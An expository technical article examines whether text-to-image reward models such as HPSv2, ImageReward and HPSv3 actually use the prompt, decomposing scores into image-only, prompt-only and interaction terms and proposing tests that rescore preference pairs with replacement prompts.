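# Testing whether text-to-image reward models use the prompt

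## Text-to-image reward models and how they are trained

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into an image. A text-to-image reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, which should be higher for images that people would like better as a response to that prompt. Most reward models learn from human choices between two images made for the same prompt, but a model can predict many of those choices from the images alone.

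If a prompt asks for a flat vector logo on a white background, a reward model that scores a polished photographic portrait above a plain logo has made a mistake, however good the portrait is. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in a generator trained against HPSv3, a reward model from 2025. Given a prompt that contained the words "2d, vector illustration, logo" and asked for a white background, the generator drew a photorealistic portrait on a black one. This is a single picture, chosen for illustration, and it shows what the generator learned to draw, which is only indirect evidence of how HPSv3 would score a logo and a portrait side by side. But Su and colleagues also describe a general drift toward photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces under HPSv3, whatever the prompt.

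### What the scores are for

Let c be the prompt, x the image and r(x, c) the reward. The simplest use of the reward is best-of-n selection, which generates n images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest r(x, c), without changing the generator. Su and colleagues use n up to 50 in their tests.

Reinforcement-learning post-training does change the generator. It adjusts the generator's parameters so that its images score higher on average, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

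maximise the average of r(x, c) − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of images has moved from the old one, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct method, which passes the gradient of the reward back into the generator during roughly the last quarter of the steps that turn noise into an image. With either method, the generator drifts toward whatever raises the score, including things the score rewards by accident. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy makes results worse by the true objective.

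Researchers also use average rewards to rank generators. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) scores each generator on 3,200 prompts, 800 in each of four styles. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by hand, and ranking them by average ImageReward score gave the same order.

### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt c, the image x_w that a person preferred, and the image x_l that lost. To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

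P(x_w preferred to x_l given c) = sigmoid(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%. If the first image scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training minimizes the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

over all the pairs. With a gap of 1 in the right direction the loss is 0.31. With the same gap in the wrong direction it is 1.31, and the update pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's.

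The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two images' scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither, so the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary. For example, on their own benchmarks, HPSv2 gives typical generators average scores in the mid to high twenties, while HPSv3 gives the best ones scores near 10. Both images in a pair also share one prompt, and the label records which image won but not why. If the winner matched the prompt better and was also sharper, the model can lower the loss just as well by learning to reward sharpness as by learning to reward the match to the prompt.

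Papers write this loss in different ways. Wu and colleagues convert the two scores into probabilities with a softmax and minimize the divergence from the human label. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) show in *HPSv3* that this reduces to the same pairwise loss, log(1 + e^(r_l − r_h)), where r_h is the winner's score and r_l the loser's. Their own model modifies the loss somewhat. It outputs a mean and a spread for each image and averages the sigmoid over both distributions, so that a doubtful label can show up as uncertainty. The gain over the plain loss was 2.2 percentage points on one test set and under 1 point on three others.

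The standard measure is pair accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred image higher. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the difference between the two scores does not matter, and both images in a pair are always scored with the same prompt.

### How the image and the prompt enter the score

The older reward models start from CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network compresses its input into a vector, and the score is the similarity of the two:

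s(c, x) = (text vector · image vector) / τ

with τ a learned scaling constant. Nothing in the image network can look for a particular word of the prompt, because the two sides meet only in that final product. PickScore and HPSv2 are both CLIP models that their developers tuned further on human preferences. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues retrained the last 20 layers of the image network and the last 11 of the text network, and they report what happens when one side stays frozen. Freezing the whole text network lowered pair accuracy from 83.3% to 82.9%. Freezing the image network lowered it to 78.4%. A frozen text network still encodes the prompt, so this does not show that HPSv2 disregards it, but most of what the preference data added went in on the image side.

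ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model. Its text and image features interact through cross-attention, which lets the model relate individual words to individual regions of the picture. A small network then reduces the combined features to one number. Xu and colleagues got 65.1% pair accuracy with BLIP and 63.0% with CLIP on the same data.

HPSv3 uses a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images. The VLM processes both the image and the prompt, and a small network on top converts its internal features into the score. Ma and colleagues identify the VLM as Qwen2-VL-7B. Su and colleagues, who compare HPSv3 with its base model, instead name the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their comparison may not use the model HPSv3 was built on.

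A VLM can also serve as a reward model without any extra output. VQAScore gives the VLM the question "Does this figure show {prompt}?" and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward, with no training on preferences. In UnifiedReward, the VLM writes its rating as text. Su and colleagues point out that its ratings of single images are therefore always whole numbers, which makes ties common. When Hong and colleagues tested it on 202 pairs of clean and visibly flawed images, 92 pairs tied.

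Unlike all of these, the LAION aesthetic predictor takes no prompt. It uses a small network over CLIP's image features to estimate how attractive a picture is. Its developers trained it on human ratings of photographs and generated images, and it helped clean the data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It is a useful baseline because it cannot judge whether an image matches the prompt. The table gives pair accuracies on ImageReward's test pairs. The aesthetic predictor's figure comes from Ma and colleagues, and the rest come from Su and colleagues.

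| Model | Where image and prompt meet | Trained on preference pairs | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | similarity of two vectors | no | 57.1% |
| PickScore | similarity of two vectors | yes | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | similarity of two vectors | yes | 65.7% |
| ImageReward | cross-attention | yes | 65.1% |
| HPSv3 | inside a VLM | yes | 66.8% |
| VQAScore | inside a VLM, probability of "Yes" | no | 56.8% |
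| UnifiedReward | inside a VLM, written rating | yes, along with single-image ratings | 60.0% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | nowhere | no | 57.4% |

VQAScore and the aesthetic predictor score within a point of each other, although VQAScore measures little except whether the picture fits the prompt and the aesthetic predictor doesn't measure that at all. On the test pairs of HPD v2, the aesthetic predictor does far better. Wu and colleagues report 76.8% for it, against 74.0% for ImageReward, 65.1% for CLIP and 83.3% for HPSv2. HPSv2 had an advantage because it was trained on that dataset. ImageReward, which wasn't, scored lower than the aesthetic predictor even though the predictor doesn't take the prompt as input.

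### What the annotators judged

The annotators' instructions make that result less odd. Each human preference dataset has its own rules for how to judge a pair of images when the better-looking one fits the prompt worse.

For ImageReward's dataset (8,878 prompts, 136,892 pairs), annotators rated each image on a seven-point scale for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, then ranked all the images for that prompt. Fidelity means that objects have the right shape and parts, such as one horn on a unicorn or two legs on Spider-Man. According to the annotation document that Xu and colleagues reproduce, fidelity and harmlessness matter more than the match between image and text for most tasks, unless one image clearly fits the text better, is only slightly worse on the other two criteria and contains nothing sensitive.

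For HPD v2 (798,090 choices), Wu and colleagues told annotators to weigh both text-image alignment and image quality, but to rank a more attractive, better-made image above one that fit the prompt better. When the images were similar in looks, annotators were to choose the one that fit the prompt better. In one worked example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head," the preferred picture has elf ears where the horns should be. It ranks higher because the other picture is blurry and badly malformed.

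The annotation guideline for HPDv3, the dataset of 1.17 million pairs used to train HPSv3, lists detail, artistry and aesthetics among the things to consider and adds a tip: "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Ma and colleagues also describe an annotation protocol whose three dimensions are prompt alignment, aesthetic quality and overall coherence. Annotators were therefore meant to consider the prompt, but not to rely on it too heavily.

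PickScore's training data comes from Pick-a-Pic, which holds about 584,000 choices made by users of a web application rather than hired annotators. The users wrote the prompts themselves. HPSv3's final training mix draws on all of these collections, plus 150,000 pairs from users of the image service Midjourney, so its labels follow several different rules.

What a reward model learns depends on the prompts as well as the rules. Before generating images for HPD v2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove artist names, platform names and image-quality terms from user prompts, partly because these style words often contradicted each other and confused annotators. The cleaned prompts mostly describe what the picture shows. Wu and colleagues also concede that their prompt sources overlook logos and graphic design, which have their own criteria. The gap may be smaller in HPDv3, which includes a design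 category, but most of these labels probably didn't train models to judge requests where style is the whole point, like the flat logo.

### Three different failures

Go back to the logo and the portrait, and suppose a reward model scores the portrait 2 points higher under the logo prompt. At least three different faults could produce that score. A simple way to tell them apart is to score the same two images again under a prompt that asks for a photographic portrait. (The numbers here are invented.)

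If the model ignores the prompt, the portrait still leads by 2 points under the new prompt. The score then depends only on the image, like the aesthetic predictor's, even though the model takes the prompt as input.

If the model handles the prompt poorly, the gap moves unreliably. The model might respond to the word "logo" but not to "white background", or respond in the wrong direction. These faults can be limited to certain kinds of detail. In tests by Su and colleagues, HPSv2 picked the true caption over one with an added object or attribute 91.9% of the time, but scored 50.0%, which is chance, on captions that differ in where an object is.

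If the model responds correctly to the prompt but gives appearance more weight, the portrait might lead by 2 points under the logo's prompt and by 6 under the portrait's prompt. The prompt shifts the comparison by 4 points in the right direction, but the logo still loses under its own prompt. Someone who needs a logo will count this as a failure. Under HPD v2's rules, scoring the portrait higher can be correct if it is the better-made image, and a model that scored the logo higher would then lose pair accuracy.

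Pair accuracy cannot separate these cases, because each test pair comes with one prompt and the prompt never changes.

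## How a reward model can predict preferences without reading the prompt

Take a set of images and a set of prompts, and score every image with every prompt, including the prompts it was not made for. Whatever happens inside the reward model, the resulting grid of scores splits into four parts:

r(x, c) = m + a(x) + b(c) + i(x, c)

Let m be the average of the whole grid. The image-only term a(x) is the average score of image x over all prompts, minus m. If a(x) is positive, the image tends to score above average whatever the prompt. The prompt-only term b(c) is the average score of all images under prompt c, minus m. The interaction term i(x, c) is the remainder, r(x, c) − m − a(x) − b(c), and it is the only part that can reflect whether this image suits this prompt better than other images do.

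Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, use this split to test classifiers that take both text and images. They delete the interaction term, keep the other three and measure how much accuracy drops. On artificial data whose labels depend only on the combination of the two inputs, a neural network fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures designed so that neither the question nor the picture is enough on its own, a model called LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture, deleting the interaction often reduced accuracy little or not at all, even for models that could relate words to parts of the image. These were classifiers rather than reward models, but ImageReward's cross-attention and the VLM inside HPSv3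 likewise make an interaction possible without guaranteeing one.

It also works the other way round. A CLIP-style score is nothing but a product of a text vector t and an image vector v, and it still has an image-only term. If t̄ and v̄ are the average vectors over the grid, then

a(x) = t̄ · (v − v̄) / τ

i(x, c) = (t − t̄) · (v − v̄) / τ

An image gets a high a(x) when its vector points toward the average prompt. Tuning the image network can therefore raise the scores of polished pictures under every prompt without changing the text network. That would fit the HPSv2 result in which freezing the text network barely reduced pair accuracy, though the result doesn't prove that this happened.

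The terms depend on which images and prompts make up the grid. If most of the prompts ask for portraits, a picture of a face will have a high a(x) partly because it fits those prompts. Su and colleagues describe an image's average over prompts as capturing aesthetic properties that don't depend on the prompt. That description is fair only if no one kind of picture suits most of the prompts.

### Which terms each comparison measures

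Score two images under one prompt and subtract:

r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c) = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [i(x₁, c) − i(x₂, c)]

Every preference pair compares two images for the same prompt, so both scores contain the same m and b(c), which cancel when we subtract one score from the other. The remaining difference depends on how highly the model scores each image in general and how well each image fits the prompt.

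Now score one image under two prompts:

r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂) = [b(c₁) − b(c₂)] + [i(x, c₁) − i(x, c₂)]

This time a(x) cancels, so the image's looks can't affect the result. A general tendency to score one prompt higher than the other could still affect it.

Only a comparison of two images under two prompts leaves the interaction by itself:

[r(x₁, c₁) − r(x₂, c₁)] − [r(x₁, c₂) − r(x₂, c₂)] = i(x₁, c₁) − i(x₂, c₁) − i(x₁, c₂) + i(x₂, c₂)

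This quantity, the double difference, is how much one image's lead over the other changes when the prompt changes. It was 4 points in the earlier example of the logo and the portrait. Unlike the separate terms, it is calculated directly from four scores and does not depend on the rest of the grid.

### Two cups and three models

Let R be a picture of a red cup and B a picture of a blue cup. Prompt p is "a red cup" and prompt q is "a blue cup". Here are invented scores from three models, with the terms they imply.

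| Model | (R, p) | (B, p) | (R, q) | (B, q) | a(R) | b(p) | i(R, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With only two images and two prompts, these terms determine the others. The blue cup's image-only term is the negative of the red cup's, and q's prompt-only term is the negative of p's. The interaction has the same size in all four cells, but opposite signs for matching and mismatched combinations. For example, model 2's four scores average 1.9 and its two scores for the red cup average 2.5, so a(R) is 2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6.

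Model 1 has no interaction. The red cup scores 2 points higher than the blue cup under both prompts, so the double difference is 0. The scores still depend on the prompt, because both images score half a point lower under "a blue cup". Anyone who tested model 1 only on the red cup would find that the correct prompt gives a higher score, 3 to 2.5, and might conclude that the model had understood the prompt. But the blue cup also scores higher under "a red cup", which is the wrong prompt for that image.

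Model 2 picks the correct prompt for both images. The red cup scores 3 with "a red cup" and 2 with "a blue cup", while the blue cup scores 1 with "a red cup" and 1.6 with "a blue cup". But with "a blue cup", the red cup still scores higher than the blue one, so someone who asked for a blue cup and used this model to choose between the two images would get the red one.

Model 3 picks the right cup for both prompts, but it fails a fixed-image test because the blue cup scores 2 with "a red cup" and only 1.5 with "a blue cup". This happens because b raises every score with "a red cup" and lowers every score with "a blue cup".

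A model ranks the two images correctly under both prompts when the interaction i(R, p) is larger than the size of the image-only term a(R). It ranks the two prompts correctly for both images when i(R, p) is larger than the size of the prompt-only term b(p). Model 2 meets only the second condition because its image-only term is too large. Model 3 meets only the first because its prompt-only term is too large.

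*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives standard names to these tests. The benchmark has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score for an example if it picks the right caption for each image, the image score if it picks the right image for each caption, and the group score if it does both. Model 2 would earn only the text score and model 3 only the image score. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes why a model like model 3 misses the text score. For both images, the model picks the caption that is more likely in general, which is right for only one of them.

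*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes a more lenient criterion than the group score, requiring only that the two correct combinations have a higher total score than the two incorrect ones. For two images and two captions, this is equivalent to checking that the double difference is positive. Random scores pass this test half the time, compared with one time in six for the group score. SigLIP-B16, an image-and-text model of the CLIP type, earned the group score on 10.25% of Winoground's examples and passed the lenient test on 67%. In more than half of the examples, therefore, the double difference was positive but at least one of the four individual comparisons was wrong.

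Zhu and colleagues conclude that the group score underestimates what models can do. That is fair for testing whether a model has any information about the match, but too generous for a reward model, because model 2 passes the lenient test and still picks the wrong cup.

### The image-only shortcut

Suppose the training data contain one pair about cups, in which a person preferred R to B for the prompt "a red cup". Models 1 and 2 both score R higher than B by 2, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.13. Model 3 scores R higher by only 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. Model 3 therefore has the highest loss, although it is the only model that would choose correctly under both prompts, and model 1, which has no interaction, ties for the lowest.

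Suppose we add the opposite pair, in which a person preferred B to R for "a blue cup". The losses on that pair are 2.13 for model 1, 0.91 for model 2 and 0.31 for model 3. Model 3 now has clearly the lowest total loss over the two pairs (0.63, against 1.04 for model 2 and 2.25 for model 1). But ordinary preference data rarely include the opposite pair. People compare images that a generator made for one prompt, and they don't normally compare the same two images again under a different prompt that reverses the winner.

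If every image in the training data appears with only one prompt, then for any reward function there is an image-only function with the same training loss. This function gives each image the score that the original function gives it when paired with its prompt. Collecting more data of this kind would not rule out such a function.

A real network can't look up every image in this way, because it has to learn patterns that carry over to new pairs. Some of those patterns depend on the prompt. To learn that a picture of three cups should lose when someone asked for four, a model has to count the cups and read the number in the prompt. But images with sharp detail, pleasant lighting and five-fingered hands tend to win under most prompts, so a model can reward these features without reading the prompt. An image also reveals much of its prompt. A generator given the prompt "a red cup" usually draws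 some sort of cup, so an image-only model can learn that badly formed cups lose without seeing the prompt. However, it can't learn that a well-formed blue cup should lose because someone asked for a red one.

How much accuracy a reward model loses by ignoring the prompt depends on how often the prompt, rather than the general quality of the images, decides the winner. Su and colleagues argue that collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove this shortcut. Choosing prompts about counting or position isn't enough either, unless the winning and losing images are also equally attractive.

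Some developers now account for this problem in their designs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The model's developers write that this type of reward captures overall preference but "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence", and they add separate scores for missing and unwanted content. This is a judgment about design, not a measurement of how much their model uses the prompt. They also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists these among the features a generator can use to raise its reward while ignoring the prompt. Random variation makes these cues less reliable, but it doesn't address others, such as composition or an attractive face.

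### A free offset for every prompt

Preference pairs put no direct constraint on b(c). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, spell this out for reward models that score text written by language models, and the argument carries over unchanged to images. Take any reward r and add an amount h(c) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, c) = r(x, c) + h(c)

Adding h(c) to the reward changes the scores of both images in a preference pair by the same amount, so the Bradley-Terry loss, the pair accuracy and the best-of-n choice are identical for r and r′. For a fixed image, however, the gap between its scores under prompts c₁ and c₂ changes by h(c₁) − h(c₂), which can be any number. Adding 1.5 points to every score that model 3 gives under "a blue cup" would make it pass both fixed-image tests without changing which cup it picks for either prompt.

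*ResponseRank* (2025) recounts a classical result about Bradley-Terry models, that the data determine all the scores up to one shared constant if chains of comparisons link all the items in both directions. Image preference data compare images only with others for the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt have their own free constant. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code. Such data can't show whether a particular poem scores higher than a particular program.

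In a trained network, b(c) still takes a definite value, because the same parameters produce the scores for every prompt. This value is a by-product of the starting model and of what the network learned about differences within pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six language reward models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same answers. Not all of the between-prompt variation in the models' scores comes from b(c), because the answers also differ from prompt to prompt, and much of the variation remained when one fixed instruction replaced every prompt.

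Training on pairs does not constrain the offset a reward model adds to all of a prompt's scores, but that offset can still carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score and then kept the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. Human ratings of the kept answers were 0.07 to 0.33 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than without the subtraction, so the averages had carried some information about which prompts had better answers. They also note that training on ratings of single answers does penalize a wrong offset. Training therefore constrains the offsets more in a reward model such as UnifiedReward, which learned partly from ratings of single images.

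The offset does no harm in most uses of an image reward. Best-of-n selection compares images for one prompt, which all have the same offset. When researchers rank generators on a common list of prompts, every generator gets the same offsets. Reinforcement learning often removes the offset. For example, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) takes a group of images for one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward before updating the generator. Its rewards are win rates within the group, but subtracting the average from raw scores would also cancel b(c). The offset does matter when someone keeps every image above a fixed score across a dataset, or when a test compares prompts for a single image.

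### What a shared image cancels

Pairs with a shared prompt leave the image-only term in the loss. Su and colleagues turn the pair around, so that one image x comes with a correct caption c_w and an incorrect caption c_l, and the reward should be higher for the correct one. Their argument for doing so starts by splitting the reward into two parts. Let A(x) be the average of r(x, c) over prompts, which is m + a(x) in the notation above, and let e(x, c) = r(x, c) − A(x) be the residual. For an ordinary pair the loss is

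−log sigmoid([A(x_w) + e(x_w, c)] − [A(x_l) + e(x_l, c)])

The two averages belong to different images, so they stay in, and training can lower the loss by changing either part. For a pair with a shared image the loss is

−log sigmoid([A(x) + e(x, c_w)] − [A(x) + e(x, c_l)]) = −log sigmoid(e(x, c_w) − e(x, c_l))

A(x) appears on both sides and cancels. If g is the remaining gap, e(x, c_w) − e(x, c_l), the gradient of the loss is

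−(1 − sigmoid(g)) · ∇g

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The image-only term has dropped out of both factors. Adding any function of the image to the reward would leave the gradient unchanged, just as adding any function of the prompt makes no difference to ordinary pairs.

Su and colleagues take this to mean that the update depends only on how well the model matches captions to the image. That goes slightly too far, because their residual still contains the prompt-only term. Since A(x) removes only m and a(x),

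e(x, c) = b(c) + i(x, c)

and the gap that training increases is

g = [b(c_w) − b(c_l)] + [i(x, c_w) − i(x, c_l)]

A model can widen this gap by learning which captions sound right, whatever the picture shows. *SugarCrepe* (2023) examined existing benchmarks in which a model must choose the correct caption for an image, and found that a blind model, which never receives the image, outperformed a wide range of models that do. Many of the wrong captions were implausible or ungrammatical, so a model could reject them from the text alone. One benchmark, for example, paired the correct caption "olives and grapes on a plate" with "olives and grapes inside a plate".

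Making each wrong caption the right one for another image closes this loophole. In the cup example, this means training on both shared-image pairs: "a red cup" should score higher than "a blue cup" for R, and "a blue cup" should score higher than "a red cup" for B. If a model has no interaction, any offset that raises the margin on one pair lowers it equally on the other. Its lowest possible total loss is 2 log 2, about 1.39, which it reaches by scoring the two captions the same. A lower loss requires a positive double difference.

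Su and colleagues' own training pairs only partly meet this condition. The ColorSwap pairs meet it because each caption, such as "a black mug with red liquid", is correct for one image and wrong for its partner. But ColorSwap supplies only about 5% of their shared-image pairs. For counting, they take a correct caption and change the number by one. If small numbers are more common among the correct captions, a model that always prefers the smaller number will choose correctly in more than half of these pairs without using the image. For spatial relations, they swap words such as "above" and "under", and some of the resulting captions will describe scenes that rarely occur. The pairs from CLEVR, which shows geometric shapes in varying colors and sizes, are probably safer because swapping the colors of a cube and a sphere gives a caption about as plausible as the original. This holds even though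 the wrong caption may have no matching image.

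## Removing or replacing the prompt

Hiding the prompt can show how many of the human choices in a dataset a model could predict from the images alone. It can also show whether a particular trained model's rankings depend on the prompt. These two results are easy to confuse, but they can differ. HPSv2, for example, might use the prompt a great deal even if an image-only model could have predicted most of the same labels.

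### What the images alone predict

The cleanest way to answer the question about the data is to train an image-only model on the same preference pairs. The simplest way to do this is to keep the architecture and give it the same fixed text for every pair, in training and in testing. In a CLIP-style model, this means using one text vector for all prompts. The gap in pair accuracy between this model and one that gets the real prompts estimates how much the prompt adds. A ready-made image-only model, such as the LAION aesthetic predictor, gives only a lower bound on the accuracy achievable from images alone, because it wasn't trained on these annotators' choices.

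The best-known evidence is of this weaker kind. It comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that the aesthetic predictor beat ImageReward on HPD v2. Their full table also includes HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, and the agreement between human annotators.

| | ImageReward test pairs | HPD v2 test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% |
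| HPS | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| PickScore | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| One person against another | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| One person against the average of several | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On HPD v2, the aesthetic predictor agrees with the human choices almost as often as one annotator agrees with another. Counting from the 50% that guessing would give, it gets 26.8 of HPSv2's 33.3 points, or about 80%. On ImageReward's pairs it gets 7.4 of 15.7 points, a little under half. (The 53.9% in the last row is strange, because it has annotators agreeing with each other more often than with their own majority. The same figure appears in the agreement table of Xu and colleagues, where the researchers agree with that majority 73.4% of the time.)

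These figures describe the labels and are only weak evidence of how HPSv2 works. Two models with accuracies of 83.3% and 76.8% could both be right on as few as 60.1% of the pairs, so HPSv2 may well use different information from the aesthetic predictor.

### Why the two datasets differ

The most likely reason for the gap between the datasets is the choice of image generators. ImageReward's images all come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts and the images Stable Diffusion made from them, so its pairs compare images of broadly similar quality. The HPD v2 test set compares images from nine generators, plus real photographs for a quarter of the prompts. Some of these generators were much weaker than others. For example, GLIDE, LAFITE and VQ-Diffusion produced images of 256 by 256 pixels, while Stable Diffusion produced 512 by 512. The resulting difference in sharpness is visible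 without the prompt.

Wu and colleagues report how often annotators agreed for each pairing of image sources in HPD v2. For GLIDE against Stable Diffusion 2.0, they agreed 93.1% of the time, and HPSv2 picked the preferred image in 98.8% of cases. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0, agreement was 65.2% and HPSv2's accuracy was 72.0%. Agreement was almost identical on ImageReward's pairs, which also compare Stable Diffusion images with each other. Agreement exceeded 80% for 23 of the 45 pairings in HPD v2. A model that only identified each image's generator and scored the image by how often people prefer that generator would get many of these pairs right.

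The annotation rules probably matter too, since the HPD v2 rules prioritize appearance over fit to the prompt. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the rules rather than the generators. Testing the aesthetic predictor separately on pairs from similar and dissimilar generators would help, but Wu and colleagues report that breakdown only for HPSv2.

ImageReward's labels could still contain shortcuts despite the 57.4%. *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains why, using language inference, where a model has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Researchers had treated the failure of hypothesis-only models as a sign that a dataset was sound. Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets in which every such model fails even though a trivial pattern across the two inputs gives the answer. In SNLI, a real dataset,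 they added simple patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model and solved 15% of the examples that others had classed as hard.

A reward model could use the prompt without checking whether the picture shows what it describes. Suppose annotators comparing two pictures prefer the glossier one when the prompt contains the word "fantasy" and the plainer one when it contains "photo", and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A model given only the images would do no better than chance if gloss were its only clue. But a model also given the prompt could get every pair right by detecting one word and measuring gloss.

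### Rescoring the same pairs

Scoring a trained model's test pairs twice, once with the true prompt and once with a replacement, tests whether the model uses the prompt. Both images in a pair get the same replacement, so the prompt-only term still cancels. Everything else must stay the same, including the model's weights, the image files and any instruction text around the prompt in a VLM. The test needs no new human labels, and 1,000 pairs take 2,000 extra scores for each kind of replacement.

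The replacement prompts differ in how much they leave for the model to match to the image. In this example, the true prompt is "a flat vector logo of a fox on a white background".

| Replacement | Example | What the model can still match |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | no text | nothing |
| Generic | "an image" | nothing specific |
| Random | "two dogs running on a beach" | usually very little |
| Similar but wrong | "a photograph of a fox on a white background" | the subject and the background, but not the style |
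| Paraphrase | "a fox logo in flat vector style, white background" | everything |

The paraphrase is a control. If rewording the prompt changes the rankings nearly as much as using a wrong prompt does, most of the change from the wrong prompt comes from sensitivity to wording. Prompt length is also worth checking for a CLIP-style model. HPSv2's text network takes at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so changes beyond that point cannot affect the score.

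Write M for the margin with the true prompt c and M′ for the margin with the replacement c′:

M = r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)

M′ = r(x_w, c′) − r(x_l, c′)

The drop in pair accuracy is the share of pairs with M above zero minus the share with M′ above zero. A ranking flips when M and M′ have opposite signs. The change in margin, M − M′, is the double difference from the previous section. Because the scale of a reward is arbitrary, it helps to divide this change by the standard deviation of M over the test set. The average absolute change is worth reporting alongside the average change, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

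Removing the prompt can flip many of a model's rankings while barely lowering its accuracy. Apart from ties, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one, so the drop in accuracy is the share of pairs where the flip hurts minus the share where it helps. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right with the true prompts and 670 with empty ones, a drop of 3 percentage points. If 80 pairs went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, 13% of the rankings flipped. If 230 went from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right, 43% flipped, and the prompt has a large effect on the rankings but hardly helps the model predict human choices.

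The two cases also differ in statistical strength. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% sampling error is 1.96 · √(0.7 · 0.3 / 1000), about 2.8 points either way. That is nearly as large as the drop itself, but it is the wrong yardstick for the drop, because the same pairs appear in both conditions. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed. If n₁ pairs went from right to wrong and n₂ from wrong to right,

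z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

With 80 and 50, z is 2.63, and the probability of a z at least that far from zero is about 0.009 if the true drop is zero. With 230 and 200, z is 1.45 and the probability is about 0.15.

Both calculations assume that pairs are independent, which is not true of the usual test sets. ImageReward's 6,399 test comparisons come from only 466 prompts, and the HPD v2 test set has about 15,300 pairs of images from 400 prompts. Pairs from the same prompt share images and any peculiarities of that prompt, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. Drawing whole prompts at random, with replacement, and recalculating the drop each time gives a more realistic interval.

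Nobody appears to have published this test for PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 or HPSv3, even though the models and much of the test data are public. The frozen-network results for HPSv2 and the caption benchmarks of Su and colleagues are no substitute, because neither involved rescoring preference pairs with a different prompt. It is therefore unknown how much pair accuracy these models would lose without the prompt.

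### Results from language reward models

The closest published results concern models that score written answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers under several kinds of replacement prompt. The random prompts were four other questions from the dataset. The similar prompts were either the four nearest questions in the dataset or three related tasks, written by a language model, that asked for something else. The generic prompts were instructions such as "Please respond."

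The first measure is how far a single answer's score falls when the prompt is wrong, in standard deviations of the original scores. On HelpSteer2, a set of questions with two human-rated answers each, random prompts lowered the scores of six reward models by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations on average. Related tasks lowered them by 1.08 to 2.55, and sub-questions of the original prompt by only 0.70 to 1.29. Answers scored higher with their own prompt than with the sub-question in 69% to 79% of cases, and higher than with all four random prompts in 88% to 99%.

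Differences between three rewordings accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores. A separate language model classified 90% of the rewordings as preserving the task, and excluding the others barely changed the results.

These drops are between scores for the same answer under different prompts, so a part of the score that depends only on the prompt could have caused them. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every answer with the same stock reply. The reply scored highest under the original prompt, rather than under one of the four random prompts, in 19% to 21% of cases, about the 20% expected by chance. The large penalties for random prompts therefore depend on the answers. When the replacement prompts came from related tasks, two of the models scored the stock reply highest under the original prompt more often than chance, so part of their penalty came from the prompts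 alone.

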